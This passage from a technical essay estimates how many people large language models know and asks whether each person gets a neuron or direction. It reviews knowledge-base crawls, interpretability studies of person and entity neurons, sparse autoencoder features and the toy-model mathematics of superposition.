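All these tests start with a list that researchers already have, so they can't measure how many people a model knows in total. Asking the model directly doesn't work either. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, and it replied that it didn't "know" any.

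In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found an indirect way to get a count. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for three-part facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The model then picked out the names in its answers, and the researchers asked it for facts about each of those, and so on for ten rounds. The chain reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

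After 27 hours, the collection, called GPTKB, contained 101 million facts about 2.9 million people, places and other things, including 281,000 people. A web search confirmed that 74% of a sample of all entries existed, but it confirmed only 31% of the facts and found another 61% plausible. Some entries were invented, including a series of fictional characters with names like "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Entries for real people were more reliable than those for fictional characters. The collection also had many duplicates, such as five different names for the river Elbe.

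The model's answers depended on which side of a relationship the researchers asked about. Of 318,000 statements that one person was another's spouse, only 8,000 also appeared with the names reversed. A crawl that follows names from one entry to the next can therefore miss people whom the model would recognise if asked about them directly.

The next version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Building it took 18 days, cost about $14,000 and produced 6.1 million entries. Web searches confirmed 85% of a sample of entries and 75.5% of the facts.

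Ghosh and colleagues counted 1,200,692 people in this version, about a fifth of all entries and almost ten times as many as the next largest class, films. They stopped the crawl after ten rounds and treat this number as a lower bound. They also wrote their prompts in English, which probably explains some of the bias in nationalities. Americans make up 31.5% of those recorded and Chinese people only about 1%. But the true number of people could also be lower, because some of the 1.2 million don't exist and others appear twice under different names.

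Some entries don't show that the model knows the person in the stricter sense. Occupation and nationality are among the most common kinds of fact in the collection, and both can often be guessed. The 1.5 million statements about a subject's notable work are better evidence, at least when they are true.

For *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) addressed the problem that different things can share a name and one thing can have several. Before adding an entry, they had the model compare it with descriptions of similar entries to check whether it was new. This keeps the city of Munich separate from the film of the same name and recognises "The Big Apple" as New York. The resulting collection has only 1.6 million entries but is much more accurate. Human checkers verified 96% of a sample of 200 entries and judged 94.5% of 200 facts to be true. If a fifth of the entries are people, as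 in the previous version, the collection includes roughly 320,000 people. The size of a crawl depends on where researchers stop it, so this smaller number doesn't mean the model knew fewer people.

### An estimate of the number of people

We can also estimate the total from below. We rank the ten million people in Wikidata by how often writers mention them, divide the ranking into bands, multiply the number of people in each band by the share that a model knows, and add up the results. We don't have accuracy figures for each band, so we have to estimate them from the tests above.

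The low estimate uses the average recognition of researchers in four of the citation bands, from 59% for those with at least 10,000 citations to 7% for those with fewer than 100. The high estimate uses the best models' scores. It applies 97%, which the largest open models reached in tier 3, to the top 100,000 people; GPT-5.5's 67.4% in tier 6 to the next 900,000; and 25%, the middle of the best results in tier 7, to the remaining nine million. Both estimates correct for guessing with the formula above and a *g* of 9%.

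| Rank by mentions | People | Share known, low | People known, low | Share known, high | People known, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10,000 | 10,000 | 55% | 5,500 | 97% | 9,700 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 32% | 29,000 | 97% | 87,000 |
| 100,001–1 million | 900,000 | 8% | 69,000 | 64% | 578,000 |
| 1–10 million | 9,000,000 | 0% | 0 | 18% | 1,580,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | about 100,000 | | about 2.3 million |

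Matching citation bands and tiers to ranks is guesswork, and the tiers include questions about places and institutions. The low estimate also describes the average across models, many of which are small, so it is almost certainly too low for a strong model of 2025 or 2026.

The bottom row matters most. It contains nine out of ten people and accounts for 70% of the high estimate but none of the low one. Each percentage point of accuracy in that row adds 90,000 people, nearly as many as the whole low estimate. The measurements are also least reliable there, since a few lucky guesses can easily add several points.

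The crawl of GPT-4.1 is a check that doesn't depend on these bands. If 85% of the 1.2 million people in its results exist, the total is about a million, which falls between the two estimates. A million is a reasonable central figure for a strong model, though it could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Language models also know about people who have no Wikidata entry, so the number of people listed there is not an upper limit. In a sample from GPTKB 2.0, 37% of entries were missing from Wikidata. If 37% of the people a model knows about were also missing, the high estimate would rise to about 3.6 million.

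### People against neurons

A million people is about 60 times the width of Llama 3.1 405B and 140 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3. Even the low estimate of 100,000 is at least six times the width of any model in the earlier table. Elhage and colleagues were therefore right if the number of people is compared with the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and mixtures of experts don't change that comparison.

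The result for a single layer depends on the design:

| Compared with | Dense models (GPT-3, Llama 3.1 405B) | Mixtures of experts (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 12,288 and 16,384: more people on every estimate | 7,168 in both: more people on every estimate |
| Neurons in one layer | 49,152 and 53,248: more people on every estimate | 1.2 million and 2.8 million: undecided |
| Neurons in the whole model | 4.7 million and 6.7 million: fewer people on every estimate | 72 million and 254 million: far fewer people |

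Even the low estimate is about twice the number of neurons in a dense layer. The central estimate of a million people is close to the number of neurons in a layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A layer of Kimi K3 has more neurons than the number of people that even the best models know about under the ten-million-person calculation, though allowing for people outside Wikidata would reverse that.

The footnote's wording suggests a comparison with all the neurons in a model, and on that reading the evidence is against its claim. Even the high estimate for much newer models, with or without the extra people, is below the total number of neurons in GPT-3, the best-known large model when Elhage and colleagues wrote. To match the newer models' own totals, the high estimate of 2.3 million would have to be about 30 times larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and more than 100 times larger for Kimi K3.

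These comparisons count the people GPT-4.1 knows about but the neurons in other models, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's design. Li estimates from its score that it knows about as much as an open model with 0.7 to 7 trillion parameters. Even with 0.7 trillion parameters, a model with the proportions of Llama 3.1 405B would have about 11 million neurons, and one with the proportions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have about 30 million. Both numbers are far larger than the roughly one million people in the crawl.

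Small dense models might come closer. Hu and colleagues cite outside guesses that GPT-4o-mini has around 8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of that size, has about 459,000 neurons. If 74% of the 281,000 people in the first crawl were real, GPT-4o-mini named about 208,000 real people, nearly half as many as Llama has neurons. The crawl could easily have missed as many people as it found, so the presumption in the footnote may still be true for a model like this.

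Large mixtures of experts probably have enough storage to know more people than they have neurons, but there are too few people for them to learn about. Each gated neuron in DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 parameters, so the model would have to store each person in fewer parameters than that. The first crawl suggests that this is possible. If GPT-4o-mini does have 8 billion parameters, and we count only the 31% of its facts that a web search confirmed, it used about 255 parameters per fact. At the crawl's average of 35 facts per entry, a person would take up about 9,000 parameters, less than half as many as a neuron. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about seven neurons for every person in Wikidata, and Kimi K3 has about 25.

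## Does knowing a person take a feature for that person?

Storing information about a million people requires a million features only if the model represents each person separately. Elhage and colleagues assume this without comment, and it is the easiest part of their argument to dispute, because a model could store that information in at least two other ways.

### Directions, attributes and lookups

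In the simplest arrangement, each person has their own direction. When a text names Tim Duncan, a retired American basketball player, the model adds a "Tim Duncan" direction to the residual stream, and later layers respond by making "basketball" or "San Antonio" more likely. A model that represents a million people this way has a million person features, and its residual stream must be in superposition.

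A model could instead describe Duncan by attributes that he shares with other people, such as American, male, athlete and tall. It would have a direction for each attribute but none for Duncan himself. Twenty yes/no attributes have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a model could distinguish about a million people using twenty features whose directions don't overlap. Sixteen coloured shapes can be described with eight features in the same way.

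Alternatively, the model might have no feature for Duncan. His name might pass through several layers of neurons that each respond to many unrelated names, and training might have adjusted those neurons jointly until their outputs added up to the right answers. In this kind of joint lookup, no neuron or direction would represent Duncan, just as no coefficient of a curve fitted to a hundred data points represents the third point.

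These arrangements are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model uses only the twenty attributes and writes each as +1 or −1. Duncan is then a list of twenty numbers, which we can treat as a direction. The dot product of this direction with Duncan's own list is 20. With anyone else's list it is at most 18, because everyone else differs from him in at least one attribute and each difference lowers the total by 2. A neuron with a threshold of 19 would therefore respond to Duncan alone, even though the model has only twenty features. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) describes a similar possibility in neuroscience, in which cells that each respond to one concept far outnumber the dimensions of the signal they all receive. So finding a direction that picks out one person doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for each person.

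*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that makes the distinction sharper. A representation with several dimensions counts as several features if we can rotate it so that it splits into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could split in the first way, and dog breeds split in the second, because a poodle is not also a beagle. A space with one direction per person would split into people, and a space of independent attributes would split into attributes. But real attributes are correlated. For example, basketball players tend to be tall, and many are American, so a real model's representation of people might not split cleanly in either way.

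### The limit on linear readouts

Shared attributes help little with facts unrelated to them. For example, knowing that someone is tall or American doesn't help a model tell whether they were born on an even-numbered day of the month. A linear readout would answer this by taking a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a person and saying yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. With the best possible weights, how many people could it classify without a mistake?

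The American information theorist Thomas Cover answered this question in 1965. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions, in general position, which means that they have no special alignments. With a threshold of zero, the number of yes/no labellings that a weighted sum can reproduce is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d* − 1)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For four points on a flat sheet, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The share is exactly half whenever *N* = 2*d*, and in high dimensions it falls very steeply around that point. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so 2*d* is 32,768. A readout of that width can almost certainly fit arbitrary labels for 32,000 people. For 34,000 people, the chance is about one in 100 billion.

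A million people is thirty times the limit. If their vectors were random and we fitted a readout to their birthdays by least squares, the readout would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the readout could use only the twenty attributes, the limit would be about forty people. People who share attributes aren't in general position, but this can only reduce the number of labellings that a readout can fit.

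The limit also applies to a model with a direction for each person, since Cover's theorem holds whatever the points represent. Telling a million people apart takes far fewer dimensions than letting a linear readout recover an arbitrary fact about each of them.

A model can get around the limit by turning the fact into an attribute. If Duncan's vector already contains a "born on an odd-numbered day" direction, any later layer can read it. But an earlier layer must have added that direction based on his name, and a linear layer could not have done this for a million arbitrary names.

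*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by researchers at Google DeepMind, illustrates the difficulty with two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Suppose that the model starts from the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. For any weighted sum *f* of the numbers in that vector,

*f*(Michael Jordan) + *f*(Tim Duncan) = *f*(Michael Duncan) + *f*(Tim Jordan),

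because both sides contain the same four names. If both players score above the threshold for basketball, at least one of the two recombined names does too.

A neuron's activation function can fix this. Let "Michael" be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and define "Jordan" in the same way. Then ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three. One such neuron for every person would be the grandest version of a feature per person, but a nonlinear lookup doesn't need one. Take these two neurons:

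*a* = ReLU(Michael + Jordan) and *b* = ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1).

| Name | *a* | *b* | Basketball score, 1 − *a* + 2*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network classifies all four names correctly. It gets Tim Duncan right because both neurons stay at zero for him. So although a model needs a nonlinear lookup for facts that shared attributes can't predict, this doesn't establish whether any part of the lookup stands for a particular person.

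### The sports of 1,500 athletes

Nanda and colleagues studied how a real model does this. They gave Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They chose sports because a name usually gives little clue to the sport, so the model has to memorise the answers. They then cut the model down to five feed-forward blocks with about 50,000 neurons in total. Given only the sum of the two name vectors, this reduced model still named the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

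One of the researchers' hypotheses was that individual neurons detect full names and output everything the model has learned about those people. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The researchers found nine facts about him that the model had learned, replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average, and measured the effect on each answer. The neurons' effects on one answer were mostly uncorrelated with their effects on another. The one moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps just because both answers are years.

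They also checked where the model combines the two names. A neuron that recognises "Michael Jordan" should respond more strongly to the full name than expected from its responses to "Michael" and "Jordan" separately. Many of the neurons that fed directly into the answer showed this excess, but in the median case only about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

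Their other hypothesis was that early layers scramble every name, famous or not, into a vector almost unrelated to all the others, and later layers look up the scrambled vectors. This would give each name something like its own direction, at least temporarily. The early layers did remove much of the additive structure, and most blocks' outputs were about 60% to 70% of the way to having none. But a linear readout of the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, whereas pure scrambling would have made the sport unreadable until the lookup began. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown ones. The researchers rejected the pure version and thought a partial version might be true.

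They did find one neuron with a recognisable function. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it responded more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. When they fixed it at its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron didn't respond only to baseball, as it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" heading.

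In another post in the series, the Google DeepMind team argued that researchers should expect such a mess whenever a model has to memorise. A sum with one term per athlete, such as 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge" + …, can describe any neuron's behaviour on a fixed list of athletes. If the sports follow no rule, this sum may be the simplest description of the neuron. The sum is always correct, but it shows only that the neuron's outputs differ between athletes, so it isn't evidence that the model contains an "is LeBron James" feature.

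One of their experiments tested more directly for person features. They removed from each athlete's vector every part that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce, then tested whether the baseball neuron could still pick out baseball players from what was left. It scored about 60%, where chance is 50%. The researchers later realised that this wasn't evidence that the model used information unique to each athlete, because the athletes' vectors are noisy and removing them can leave some of the shared "baseball" signal behind.

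*Fact Finding* is therefore good evidence against a neuron for each athlete but weak evidence against a direction for each. Nanda and colleagues thought it fairly likely that the model had an intermediate "is Michael Jordan" feature, which a very large sparse autoencoder might learn.

Other experiments suggest that models organise some of their knowledge by the kind of question. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that handle one relation, whoever the question is about. Switching off more of a relation's neurons made the model lose more facts of that kind. Some neurons served several relations, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved the answers for another. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" through several independent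 mechanisms, whose contributions add up in favour of the correct answer. If the question supplies part of the answer, the information from the name can be quite vague.

### Neurons for Obama and Paris

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found neurons tied to particular people and things, which *Fact Finding* had not. They searched Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B for neurons tied to 200 popular people, places, films and other things, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each name, they picked the neuron whose activation was most consistently strong. For 198 of the 200 names, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

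They then reversed the neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by a negative number. When they set the neuron for Barack Obama to −3 times its normal activation, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 names, 131 neurons passed this test, including 26 of the 48 for names in a list of "people" that also contains Apollo and Thor.

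Yona and colleagues also tried to evoke a person without the name. They replaced "Barack Obama" in a question with "X", set the model's vector at that position to an average over many entities, and switched on the Obama neuron. They did this for 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they switched on a neuron for something else. For each name they tried strengths of up to 200 and kept the best, which somewhat inflates the result. But the same neuron usually responded to misspellings of Obama's name, and another responded to Paris in several scripts, so these neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters.

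The finding may be partly specific to Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 40 neurons passed the suppression test, and switching on the neuron restored knowledge in only 5 cases. In OLMo 7B, it restored knowledge in 23 of 37.

A neuron may also respond to more than one thing. One neuron ranked highest for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Less famous names could share neurons much more widely without affecting these tests, and they would probably have to. Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons per layer, or about 114,000 in its first six layers, while the first GPTKB crawl extracted the names of about 208,000 real people from GPT-4o-mini, which may be similar in size.

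### Grandmother cells in the brain

Yona and colleagues took their title from an old dispute in neuroscience, which the 2022 footnote also mentions. Jerome Lettvin invented the "grandmother cell" in the late 1960s. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020), he meant it to ridicule the idea that single neurons encode specific concepts. Horace Barlow defended a milder version of that idea, in which each perception depends on a fairly small number of active cells among many silent ones.

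The idea became more respectable in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from eight epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The researchers showed them pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, usually about 90 in a session. Of 993 recorded units, some of which were small groups of neurons, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. Those 51 included the Jennifer Aniston neuron and a unit that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

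These neurons were too easy to find to be grandmother cells in the strict sense. If a patient recognised 10,000 things and each neuron responded to exactly one, a session with 90 pictures should produce a response in about 1% of neurons, but Quiroga's group found responses in 13% of units. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quiroga, made this argument statistically and estimated that a neuron in this region responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person recognises. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them, and each thing would activate millions of the region's billion or so neurons. The true share could be lower, because electrodes easily miss neurons that are nearly always silent and the researchers favoured pictures of people the patients knew well.

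The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that critics had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. He thought no serious proponent claimed that there was only one cell per person, since the brain could keep many copies. He added that a cell for one face might respond weakly to a similar face without helping to represent it. David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed representations, in which many cells jointly represent each thing, and that he could not say what it would mean for a cell to be dedicated to one thing. Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman answered that real data don't separate the two schemes cleanly. They preferred to measure how sparse a code is, and thought sparsity could differ between brain areas.

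Bowers' distinction between responding to something and representing it also matters for language models. A neuron that responds to Obama and, more weakly, to other presidents could be an Obama neuron with some interference or a president neuron that Obama activates most strongly. Its activations alone cannot show which it is, so Yona and colleagues' tests, which suppressed neurons or switched them on, are more informative than their search.

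The counting argument is a poor objection to grandmother cells in the brain. Rob Jenkins and colleagues estimated in 2018 that people know about 5,000 faces on average, so the medial temporal lobe alone has about 200,000 neurons for each face. A large mixture of experts also has more than enough neurons in total to have one for each person, although Elhage and colleagues thought the argument was stronger for artificial networks.

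### Directions for people

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for person features that don't line up with neurons. Some of the directions they have found this way are about people in general. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched existing autoencoders for units that were active on one class and inactive on the other.

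The best units worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Adding the unknown-name direction to the smaller model's activations made that model refuse almost all of 100 test questions. The same method also made it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-name direction also weakened later layers' attention to the name, and those layers need that attention to retrieve facts.

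*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport "Michael Batkin", an invented person, plays. Features linked to declining to answer were active by default. Jordan's name activated features for known names, which suppressed these default features and let the model answer "basketball". The default features stayed active for Batkin, and the model replied that it could not identify him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

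"Known to the model" is an attribute many people share, like "American" or "tall". These experiments therefore show that models represent some things about people through shared directions, and that a model can store whether it knows somebody separately from what it knows about them. They don't show how the model distinguishes Jordan from other people it knows.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its largest autoencoder had units for individual people, including the physicist Richard Feynman, the chemist Rosalind Franklin and the aviator Amelia Earhart. But a unit's label can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers named the study's best-known unit after the Golden Gate Bridge because of the texts that activated it most strongly,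 although most of the texts that activate it have nothing to do with the bridge. A "Rosalind Franklin" unit could similarly respond mostly to text that isn't about her, and then it would be wrong to count it as a feature for one person.

The autoencoder also lacked units for many things the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of them. To see what determines whether a concept gets a unit, Templeton and colleagues compared chemical elements, cities, animals and foods of different frequencies. The more often a concept appeared in the data, the more likely it was to have a unit, and larger autoencoders had units for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a unit when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working units. In the largest autoencoder, about 12 million of the 34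 million units worked, so that frequency was a little below one in 12 million tokens.

If people follow the same pattern, about 800 of them would have at least an even chance of getting a unit. This estimate uses the earlier assumptions that one token in 1,000 mentions a person and that mentions follow Zipf's law across a million people. The person at rank *r* then accounts for about 7/(100,000 × *r*) of all tokens, which falls to one in 12 million at about rank 800. Counting pronouns and other indirect references would raise the number of people, perhaps to a few thousand. The autoencoder would need about 14 billion working units to give the millionth person an even chance. An obscure person's absence from today's autoencoders is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model has a feature for them.

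A toy experiment suggests why a model itself might also treat famous people differently. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks to compress inputs with 10,000 sparse features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction and spaced the directions evenly around a circle. With many examples, it represented five of the underlying features and mostly ignored the rest. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, it got its own direction alongside four of the general features and displaced the fifth.

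A frequently mentioned person resembles the repeated example, because the same combination of facts keeps recurring and is useful to store as a unit. For a person with a few hundred mentions, a model might instead combine general attributes with a few unusual facts from a joint lookup. The analogy is loose, since those networks had only two dimensions and were reconstructing random inputs. But a mixture of the two strategies would explain why Yona and colleagues found neurons for some celebrities while *Fact Finding* found tangled representations for its 1,500 athletes, though the two studies also used different models and methods.

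The argument about width still holds with such a mixture. If a model knows a million people, the number of separate directions would exceed the width of Llama 3.1 405B if only one in 60 of them had one, or the width of Kimi K3 if one in 140 did. Either fraction is still far more people than any of these studies tested individually.

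## Why does sparsity let features share neurons, and which ones share?

If a large model has separate directions for even a small share of the people it has learned about, those directions have to overlap. The interference might make it better to leave some people out. Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when storing more features than dimensions lowers the loss, and how this depends on how rare the features are.

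### The toy network

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues thought of this list as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

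*h* = *Wx*, then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The columns of *W* are again the feature directions, so multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives one reading per feature. The bias *b* adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the average of

*I*₁(*x*₁ − *x*′₁)² + *I*₂(*x*₂ − *x*′₂)² + …

Here a feature's importance, *I*, is the weight on its errors. How much storing the feature reduces the loss depends on both this weight and how often the feature is present.

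The model's only activation function is a ReLU at the output, so its *m* hidden numbers are strictly speaking dimensions, like those of the residual stream, not neurons.

### Why a linear network gains nothing from sharing

Without the ReLU, the loss has a simple form. If the features are independent and we rescale them to have an average of zero and a variance of one, it is

the sum over features of *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + the sum over pairs of different features of *I*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

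Elhage and colleagues adapted this split from earlier work on how linear networks learn. They call one sum the feature benefit, because a feature adds *I*ᵢ to the loss if the network ignores it and nothing if its direction has length one. The other sum, interference, grows with every overlap between feature directions.

Take two equally important features, A and B, and a single dimension, so that their directions are just two numbers, *a* and *b*. The loss is then

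(1 − *a*²)² + (1 − *b*²)² + 2*a*²*b*² = 1 + (1 − *a*² − *b*²)².

This error can't fall below 1, which is also the error from storing A perfectly and dropping B. Sharing the dimension can give the same error, for example with *a*² = *b*² = ½. But if A is even slightly more important than B, sharing is worse than giving A the whole dimension. Likewise, a larger linear network with *m* dimensions does best by storing the *m* most important features and ignoring the rest.

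Sparsity doesn't help a linear network fit more features into its neurons. Making all the features rarer reduces the benefit of representing extra features and the interference they cause by the same factor, because a feature that is present alone still causes false readings of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

ReLU removes many of these false readings. If A and B point in opposite directions and only A is present, the reading for B is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. The network makes an error only when both are present. With *p* = 0.01, both are present on one input in 10,000, while exactly one is present on about 200 in 10,000.

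Overlaps are harder to handle when feature directions point partly the same way, because the false readings are positive. A small negative bias can push these readings below zero, but it also lowers the true ones. The trained networks partly made up for this by lengthening the feature directions.

Shi and colleagues calculated how much a ReLU helps recover two features that are either fully on or off and share one dimension in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the readout explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, where *p* is the probability that each feature is on. This is about 99% at *p* = 0.01.

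### More features as they become rarer

In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was present on 20% of inputs, it stored the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left out the fifth. When each was present on 10% of inputs, it stored all five as a pentagon.

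The pentagon causes more interference than the pairs. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a reading of about 0.31 times its own value for each of its two neighbours. The bias can only partly remove these readings. The overlaps with the other two features are larger in magnitude, at −0.81, but they cause no error when a feature is present alone, because ReLU sets the negative readings to zero.

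In the experiment with twenty features in five dimensions, the network represented only the five most important features when all the features were always present, as a linear network would. As the features became rarer, the less important ones started to share dimensions, while the most important had dimensions of their own for longest. The features first shared in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later in more complicated arrangements. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

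The shapes depend on several features rarely being present at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, ReLU removes the false readings for the other two, and the network recovers the feature exactly. If all three are present with the same value, their directions add up to zero, so the hidden values are the same as for an empty input and no readout, however complicated, could tell the two inputs apart.

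### Two features in one dimension

We can work out the smallest case by hand. Suppose feature A has importance 1 and feature B has importance *I*, each occurs independently with probability *p*, and the network has one dimension and no bias. When a feature occurs, its value is uniformly random between 0 and 1, so the average square of the value is 1/3.

If the network stores A exactly and leaves out B, its error is B's full value whenever B is present, so the average loss is *Ip*/3. If it stores B and leaves out A, the average loss is *p*/3.

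If it stores A and B in opposite directions, the hidden number is *x*_A − *x*_B. The reading for A is ReLU(*x*_A − *x*_B), and the reading for B is ReLU(*x*_B − *x*_A). Both are exact unless both features are present. Suppose then that A has the value 0.7 and B has 0.2. The network outputs 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so each reading is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. For two random values between 0 and 1, the smaller one has an average square of 1/6. Both features are present with probability *p*², so sharing costs

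(1 + *I*)*p*²/6.

This is less than *Ip*/3 when *I* is greater than *p*/(2 − *p*), and less than *p*/3 when *I* is smaller than (2 − *p*)/*p*. When *I* is between these limits, sharing the dimension is better than giving it to either feature alone.

| Probability that a feature is present | Importance of B for which sharing wins | Factor by which sharing cuts the loss when *I* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
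| 0.5 | 1/3 to 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1/19 to 19 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1/199 to 199 | 100 |

At *p* = 0.01, storing both features would give the network a lower loss even if B were a hundred times less important than A. This is because dropping a feature adds loss proportional to *p*, while sharing adds loss proportional to *p*².

The advantage of sharing depends somewhat on the values that features take. In Shi and colleagues' version, features are either on or off, so A and B always cancel completely when both are present. Dropping one feature gives an expected loss of *p*, and sharing gives 2*p*². For equally important features, sharing is therefore better only if *p* is below one half.

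Elhage and colleagues plotted the results for this smallest network in what they call a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam at different temperatures and pressures. They varied the importance of B from 0.1 to 10 and *p* from 1 down to 0.01, trained ten networks for each combination, and discarded the worst one. Sharp boundaries separate the regions where the network ignores B, shares the dimension, or gives the whole dimension to B. By the formulas above, sharing should be the best option at every importance in the diagram once *p* is below about 0.18.

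The boundaries are sharp because the network switches between quite different arrangements. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly as *I* grows. But once ignoring B gives a higher loss than sharing, the best weight for B jumps from 0 to −1, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

The hand calculation, like the theoretical version of the diagram, compares only three arrangements, but a network can also have weights in between. For small *p*, dropping B stops being the best option at an importance of about 0.43*p*, slightly below the 0.5*p* that the formula gives. At that point B's weight still jumps, but from 0 to about −0.59 rather than to −1.

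When features are common, the three arrangements leave out a more important case. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss of the network without a bias and found a region he called "confused feature". When both features are common and important, the network represents them in the same direction, with weights near 0.71, and outputs the average of their values for both. For *I* = 1, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. This is always lower than the loss from dropping either feature, and it is lower than the loss from using opposite directions once *p* exceeds 4/7.

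In that region the network stores both features in some sense but can't distinguish them, so counting them as two recoverable features would be misleading. Sharing has a lower loss than dropping a feature here because the network has no bias. With a bias, a network that drops B can output B's average value, *p*/2, which lowers its loss to *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as sharing. For rare features this correction is tiny, so the argument for sharing still holds.

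### A fraction of a dimension

With more than two features, we need a way to measure how much room each one gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / the sum over all features *j*, including *i*, of (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all the features in a layer add up to at most the layer's number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula is equivalent to one that Elhage and colleagues had called feature dimensionality.

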